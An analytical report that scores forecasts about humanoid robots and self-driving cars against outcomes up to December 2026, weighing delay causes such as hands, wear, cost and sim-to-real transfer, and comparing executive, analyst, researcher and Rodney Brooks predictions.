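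Carmakers have so far pulled back from using humanoids in final assembly, but they still plan to sell them. The digest reports that XPeng raised its budget for developing humanoids from 10 billion to 50 billion yuan. According to 钛媒体's *车企的焦虑，都在押注机器人*, XPeng's robot business raised more than $900 million from investors in August, and Chery said that its robot company had delivered over 3,000 machines, two-thirds of them outside China. Experts cited in the digest expected humanoids to take another three to five years to mature.

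### Which delays better simulation could have shortened

The table sorts the causes by type. The last column is a judgement based on what simulation has achieved in experiments.

| Cause | Programmes | Could better simulation have shortened the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills fail to transfer to the physical robot | None names it, but the poor accuracy in car plants may include it | Yes |
| Hands | Optimus | Partly. It can help design hands and train grasps, but cannot make the gears |
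| Wear | Optimus, carmakers | A little. It can guide the design, but durability still takes hours on real machines |
| Too little training data | Optimus, Atlas | Partly, and most for rigid objects |
| Manufacturing | Blue Jay, Optimus | A little. It can test a factory layout, but not create suppliers |
| Site integration | Blue Jay, carmakers | Partly, if the simulation covers the whole site and its staff |
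| Cost | Blue Jay, carmakers | Partly, by making robots faster and reducing the number of prototypes |
| Change of strategy | Blue Jay | No |

Atlas is included because its owner still needs data before selling the robot widely, not because it is late. The causes of delay also overlap. For example, a hand that wears out quickly raises the cost of each job, stops the line and gives the robot fewer hours of practice to learn from. Fixing one cause may therefore save more or less time than expected.

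Transfer failure is the only cause with a plain "yes", and nobody cites it. Transfer may still be an unsolved problem, because a company whose robot cannot repeat on hardware what it learned in simulation has little to unveil, and so is likely to hit the failure before it announces a date. If the failure comes later, the company may describe it differently. When Musk says that the AI needs more work, or a carmaker complains of accuracy, the cause could be a simulator with the wrong friction or a camera that sees poorly in the plant's lighting.

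Companies also choose which causes to give. Blaming hands and gears is convenient for Tesla, which tells investors that its strength is in manufacturing and that no rival can build such a robot at scale. It was also convenient for Amazon to say it was "experimenting" with a project that it had presented as core technology three months before halting it. The unnamed people who blamed Blue Jay's cost could speak more freely, but readers cannot judge what they knew or whether they had favoured another robot. Geely's comparison with industrial robots is easier to check because other plants can compare its figure with their own maintenance records.

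Press attention to famous failures can also make delays look far more common than they are. Suppose that 30 of 100 robot programmes run late or stop, and that the press covers 20 of those but only 10 of the 70 that go to plan. Two-thirds of the stories would be about late or stopped programmes, although the true rate is 30%. Pilots that end without an announcement make failures look rarer than they are.

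## Forecasts and surveys scored against what happened

Forecasts recorded in advance give a fairer count of missed dates than press reports do, because they include the ones that came true. Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted almost exactly when a two-legged robot would outrun people, but their date for a robot that folds laundry as fast as a shop worker was at least five years too early. None of the 18 dates that executives gave for self-driving cars was met under a strict definition.

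### How to score a dated forecast

A scorer first has to decide which stage the forecast refers to and how much human help it allows. *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* describes the launch of NEO, a home robot that its maker, 1X, billed as ready for consumers, though a person standing off to the side was steering it. The launch therefore showed that the hardware worked, but not that the robot could do housework alone.

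Once the stage is fixed, the score is a simple ratio:

score = time taken / time forecast

A score of 1 means the event happened on time, 2 means it took twice as long as forecast, and anything below 1 means it came early.

Suppose a maker promises a robot in paid service within one year. The year passes without the robot, and the maker now expects it three years after the original promise. The forecast scores at least 3, because the new date may slip too. This assumes the robot won't arrive sooner than the maker now expects. The time elapsed so far shows only that the score is above 1.

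A short forecast can have a high ratio even when the delay is small. According to Brooks, Elon Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of that year. By late November 2026, riders had logged 518 of Tesla's Cybercabs across Texas. If that counts as meeting the target, Tesla took up to 13 months instead of two or three, a ratio of about 5. A ten-year forecast that missed by the same amount, less than a year, would have a ratio of only 1.1.

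### Company leaders

Brooks's January 2026 scorecard reproduces 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and Brooks counts none as met. A car promised at the start of 2017 for the end of 2018, and still undelivered in January 2026, would have taken at least 4.5 times as long as promised (nine years divided by two).

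A more lenient judge might give some credit for Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Brooks holds the executives to what people understood by "self-driving" at the time, which was a car that needs no human input once it has a destination, and often one that a family could own. For privately owned cars, the strict verdict is hard to dispute. *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"* (권, 2026) reports on a November briefing by Deepu Talla, NVIDIA's robotics head. Talla said that Tesla's software could drive for three to five hours without the driver stepping in, but needed more time to handle different cities and satisfy regulators.

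| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 dates for self-driving cars | By 2017 | By 2025 | None met, by Brooks's definition | All above 1 |
| Optimus in high production for other companies | July 2024 | 2026 | Tesla expects first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | At least 1.4 |
| 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin | October 2025 | End of 2025 | 518 Cybercabs logged across Texas | Up to about 5 |
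| Five more cities for Waymo | By the end of 2025 | End of 2026 | Ten more metropolitan areas | Below 1 |
| Humanoids match human-level ability | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Not in handling objects | Due within weeks |

The last forecast comes from Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. When asked at the CES trade show in January 2026 how long humanoids would take to match human-level ability, he answered "This year," according to TechSpot (2026), which notes that NVIDIA's success depends partly on progress in robotics. Huang was right about running, since a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April. But his colleague Talla disagreed about hands ten months later, saying that robots' "brains" were not yet good enough for very precise work with five fingers and that this needed considerable further research.

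Some of Huang's other forecasts cannot be scored. In 2025 he said the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner, and a year later he said it was "nearly here" (Goldman, 2026, *A year ago, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the 'ChatGPT moment' for robotics*). Neither forecast gives a date, and a "ChatGPT moment" could mean a striking demonstration or millions of paying customers.

Company leaders' forecasts also differ. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports Musk's view that Tesla could sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst expected it to take ten years for robots to do useful work in homes. Both could be right, because a company can sell a robot before the robot can do much useful work.

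Brooks quotes an unnamed chief executive of a humanoid company who expects humanoids in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. In the first half of 2026, perhaps fewer than 700 humanoids went to homes worldwide.

### Market analysts

Most analyst forecasts for humanoids are too long-range to check against current sales. For example, Morgan Stanley projects nearly one billion humanoids by 2050, in a market worth more than $5 trillion, according to Newsroom America.

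Makers shipped about 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, which suggests around 54,000 for the year. Shipments would have to grow from there by about 43% a year for 24 years to put a billion robots into use by 2050, even if no robot ever wore out. Research firms disagree about how many humanoids are shipping, but doubling the starting number would reduce the required growth only to about 39%.

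Humanoid shipments almost quadrupled in a year, which is much faster growth than Morgan Stanley's projection requires. But few complex products sustain such growth for long. Brooks calls the growth in SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket launches, 38% a year over eight years, very high for any complex technology. The projection requires slightly faster growth than that for three times as long.

Makers would ship about 77,000 humanoids in 2027 on a steady path to a billion. Sales that year could easily pass 77,000 and still be the peak of a short boom in laboratory robots and robots rented out to dance. Shipment counts include robots that do no routine work, so even an accurate shipment forecast would not accurately predict deployment.

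Analysts overestimated revenue from a related technology, electric air taxis, which take off vertically like helicopters. Brooks recalls a PitchBook report that predicted $1.5 billion of worldwide revenue from them in 2025. The actual revenue from flights was zero. The analysts had forecast sales of the service before anyone had shown a working version of it, whereas humanoid makers at least have products that customers buy.

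### Researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016 about when machines will be able to do particular tasks. In the first survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, received 352 responses, about 21% of the researchers they contacted. Three of the 32 tasks needed a robot body:

- folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee
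- assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised robot hardware
- beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets, on two legs

The researchers forecast when each task would become "feasible", which the survey defined as when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. This comes well before any customer relies on the robot. About 30 people answered each question.

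The table shows the year by which the median researcher gave a 50% chance of success. The 2016 and 2022 dates come from Alexander's comparison in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2019 dates come from a separate survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which had fewer than 20 answers per task.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | 2022 survey | Position in December 2026 | Score of the 2016 forecast |
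|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2021–22 | 2029 | 2027 | Apparently unmet | At least 1.9 |
| LEGO | 2026 | 2028 | 2027 | Apparently unmet | At least 1.05 |
| 5 km race | 2026 | not available | 2032 | Met in April 2026 | 1.0 |

No robot has raced the best human runners over five kilometres, but Lightning ran a half-marathon at an average of 25.1 km/h. At that pace, it would cover five kilometres in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. The course was mapped in advance and Lightning fell once, but the survey's wording allows both. The 2016 forecast was therefore right to within a few months. Researchers in 2022 had seen six more years of progress, but they forecast ten years for something that took less than four, which gives a score of about 0.4.

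The evidence on laundry is less direct. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 90% chance that laundry folding would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. ScienceBlog reports that robots succeed at roughly 12% of real household tasks such as folding laundry and washing dishes. That figure covers a mixture of tasks and does not measure folding speed, but it is far from what a shop worker can do. Stanford HAI (2026) also describes AI's move into physical spaces as still at an early stage.

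The scores depend on how Grace and colleagues asked the question. They asked some people for the year in which a task would reach a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. The two groups gave different answers, although the questions are logically equivalent. Combining both groups gives a median of 8.4 years for LEGO and 11.8 for the race, instead of ten for each, which would make the scores at least 1.25 for LEGO and about 0.84 for the race.

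Whenever researchers were surveyed, they predicted that robots would be able to do laundry in five to ten years. Across all the milestones, Alexander found that the median date moved back three years in the six years between the surveys. Alexander suggests that researchers may partly be choosing a number that makes a task sound hard but possible, rather than working out a date.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, two and a half years before Lightning's race. The average forecast for the race was about three and a half years earlier than in 2022, so researchers had already begun to correct their forecast for running. Their forecasts for laundry and LEGO, which involve handling objects, changed too little to rule out chance.

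**Scoring the probabilities.** A ratio uses only the median date and ignores how sure the researchers were. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Levermore (2023) used this method on the 2016 survey and found a score of 0.21 across all 32 tasks. Moving every date later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27 or 0.29, respectively. The surveyed researchers had expected around nine tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. Text and coding had progressed faster than they forecast, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

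The judgement about robotics rested on little evidence in 2023. By Levermore's method, the researchers had given laundry a 50% chance of being achieved by then, and LEGO and the race 10% each. Robots had achieved none of the three, so the Brier scores were 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01. Their average of 0.09 was better than the score for all 32 tasks. Only laundry was late in 2023, and robots later achieved the race on time.

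The 2019 survey also asked about assembling IKEA furniture, and the median forecast was 5.5 years. More than seven years later, Epoch AI still places flat-pack assembly in its "early research stage", so this forecast scores at least 1.3.

### Rodney Brooks

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Brooks concludes that they have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought them very pessimistic.

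The table lists Brooks's predictions that are most relevant to robots. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), he declared several of them correct before their dates arrived.

| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict | A more lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi that stops anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | Still open | Wrong, because Waymo offers something close to it in San Francisco |
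| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, called early | Probably correct |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | 2028 | Correct, called early | The same |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Correct, called early | The same |
| Robot on sale that can get around almost any US home | 2030 | Open, with not even a laboratory demonstration yet | Open |
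| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040) | Open | Open |

The main objection to Brooks's results is that his strict definitions make his predictions harder to prove wrong. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the taxi in the first row. The service had arrived seven years after a prediction that allowed at least 14, which would give a score of 0.5 or less. But Brooks does not count it, because remote staff sometimes advise the cars and the cars don't always stop where passengers ask.

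Brooks's defence is reasonable, because companies in 2018 were promising cars that needed no remote human help. A forecaster who doubted that promise shouldn't be marked wrong because the companies delivered something else. But passengers care more about riding with nobody in the driver's seat than about who is advising the car, and someone who used the 2018 prediction to plan a taxi business would have been badly misled.

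A "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right because it holds as long as nothing happens. Someone who had said "no earlier than 2100" about every robot would have an almost perfect record today. Forecasts with a "by" date are harder tests. Brooks gave both kinds of date for robot hands, although he qualified "by 2040" with "I hope".

Judging a prediction before its deadline can also introduce errors. Brooks assumed that Waymo would go from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached 15 metropolitan areas by November. To reach 50 in 2027, it would have to slightly more than triple, about as much as it grew in 2026, and one metropolitan area can include several of the 100 biggest cities. The prediction will probably still hold, particularly because Waymo is barred from California's freeways, but it is less certain than Brooks's reasoning suggested.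 Brooks also expected Tesla's Cybercab, which already carries paying passengers, to take much longer than it did.

**Hands beyond 2036.** In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks forecast that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". The evidence so far supports Brooks. The hands are the unfinished part of Optimus. Talla's comments support Brooks's view of the present, though not necessarily of 2036. Brooks says suction grippers have improved greatly in eight years, while hands with fingers have progressed very slowly and learning methods have not sped up that progress.

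But "pathetic" is hard to score, because Brooks accepts that robots' dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic. A fairer test would use a task named in advance, such as folding shirts at a shop worker's speed with a hand that any business can buy. The new forecast also makes the 2018 one harder to meet. If robot hands remain far below human ones until 2036, dexterous hands would have to become generally available within four years to meet the 2040 date, unless "dexterous" means well short of human.

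Brooks has a commercial interest too, because his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, which compete with humanoids for some of the same work.

### Moving or handling, demonstration or deployment

Some forecasts may have been too early because people underestimate either how hard it is for robots to handle objects or how long deployment takes, whatever the task. The table sorts the forecasts by object handling and by deployment.

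| | Demonstration or feasibility | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Moving** | 5 km race: 1.0 for the 2016 forecast, about 0.4 for the 2022 one | Self-driving cars: 18 of 18 late, by Brooks's definition. Waymo's new cities in 2026: early |
| **Handling objects** | Laundry: at least 1.9. IKEA furniture: at least 1.3. LEGO: at least 1.05 | Optimus for other companies: at least 1.4 |

Neither the task nor the stage of development is enough to explain the results alone. Self-driving cars arrived late even though they touch nothing in normal use. Researchers misjudged laundry even though they were asked only whether a laboratory could do it. The forecasts that proved accurate or too cautious mostly concern moving, either in demonstrations or in a service that already worked. Waymo promised five cities after spending almost 17 years reaching its first five, when it knew what a new city required.

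Optimus, which met its prototype date but not its date for supplying other companies, shows the effect of the stage within one programme.

Movement can also be hard to forecast. A robot in a cluttered home has to move well and cope with steps, and Brooks knows of no laboratory demonstration of this. A race course is also much simpler than a city full of traffic, so the difference between the race and the cars partly reflects difficulty as well as stage. The table contains only a handful of forecasts, and the 18 executives read the same news and watched each other, so their errors are not independent.

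### Forecasts about AI software

Forecasts about AI that runs only on computers have erred in the opposite direction. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and skilled general forecasters had been much too cautious and AI experts somewhat too cautious, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Two of the forecasts covered AI companies' revenue and scores on a mathematics benchmark, neither of which requires a robot, so Todd's finding is a poor guide to robot timelines.

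The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an extreme case. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute wrote up the results, a model had already scored 33% on one version of the test, apparently reaching the 2030 forecast years early. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

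Even software forecasts were not all cautious. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

A likely reason for the contrast is that software can be put to use much sooner after it works. A company can offer a model to millions of people soon after it passes a test, while a robot that passes a test still needs factories, spare parts, safety evidence and a place to work. The scores for laundry and self-driving cars suggest that people who have watched chatbots improve faster than forecast should not expect the same of humanoids.

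### Forecasts that mention simulation

None of these forecasts stated how much time simulation would save, though Huang's came closest. In his January 2026 keynote, described in van der Hoeven's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, Huang presented robots and autonomous vehicles as a new phase of AI built on simulation, synthetic data and onboard computing. But his "this year" forecast did not depend on any particular result in simulation, so if it failed, we could not tell from that which assumption was wrong.

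Talla more specifically recommended testing robots in digital twins of factories before they start work in the real ones. Talla also listed what makers must achieve before they can sell robots by the million: accuracy across many tasks, reliability over many repetitions, safety, an affordable price and people's acceptance. But Talla did not estimate how many months simulation would save.

Brooks's forecast rests partly on the opposite view, that current training methods ignore the forces and inertia of real bodies or try to cancel them out, and so treat robots like "characters in video games". If that is right, more simulated practice will not produce dexterous hands. Policies trained only in simulation have since put pots on cooktops and hung up mugs, which counts against the strongest form of this argument. But those tasks needed much less dexterity than a human hand has, so they do not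 settle the forecast for 2036.

A more useful forecast would predict both when a robot will be able to do a task and how long it will then take to deploy. For example, a maker could predict that a policy trained only in simulation will fold 95% of a shop's shirts on a physical robot by June 2028, and that a customer will pay for the work two years later. If the robot met the first date but the maker found no customer until 2034, the maker would know that it had estimated training time well but underestimated the time to deployment.

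### Vague wording and memorable forecasts

Vague wording tends to favour the forecaster. Robots have "human-level ability" in running but not in using their hands, and Huang could cite whichever example suits him. The AI Impacts surveys are worded more carefully but still leave room for argument, because a laboratory may be able to do something within a year and never try. Levermore dealt with this by counting only achievements that laboratories had made public and allowing them an extra year. With the same allowance, the researchers' 90% forecast for laundry could not be judged wrong until mid-2027.

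The way these predictions were selected makes company leaders look like worse forecasters. Brooks collected the 20 executives' predictions to show how strong the hype had been, so they are weak evidence about the average executive. Cautious forecasts also attract less attention. Brooks cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which several heads of humanoid companies tried to lower expectations, but Huang's two-word statement two weeks later is easier to remember.

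The surveys avoid most of this problem because they record every answer before anyone knows which will prove wrong. But they share only three physical tasks, and none involves a robot that a customer pays for. A survey of robot makers and their customers that collected dates for each stage, from laboratory transfer to operation at scale, would better show how late deployment usually is.
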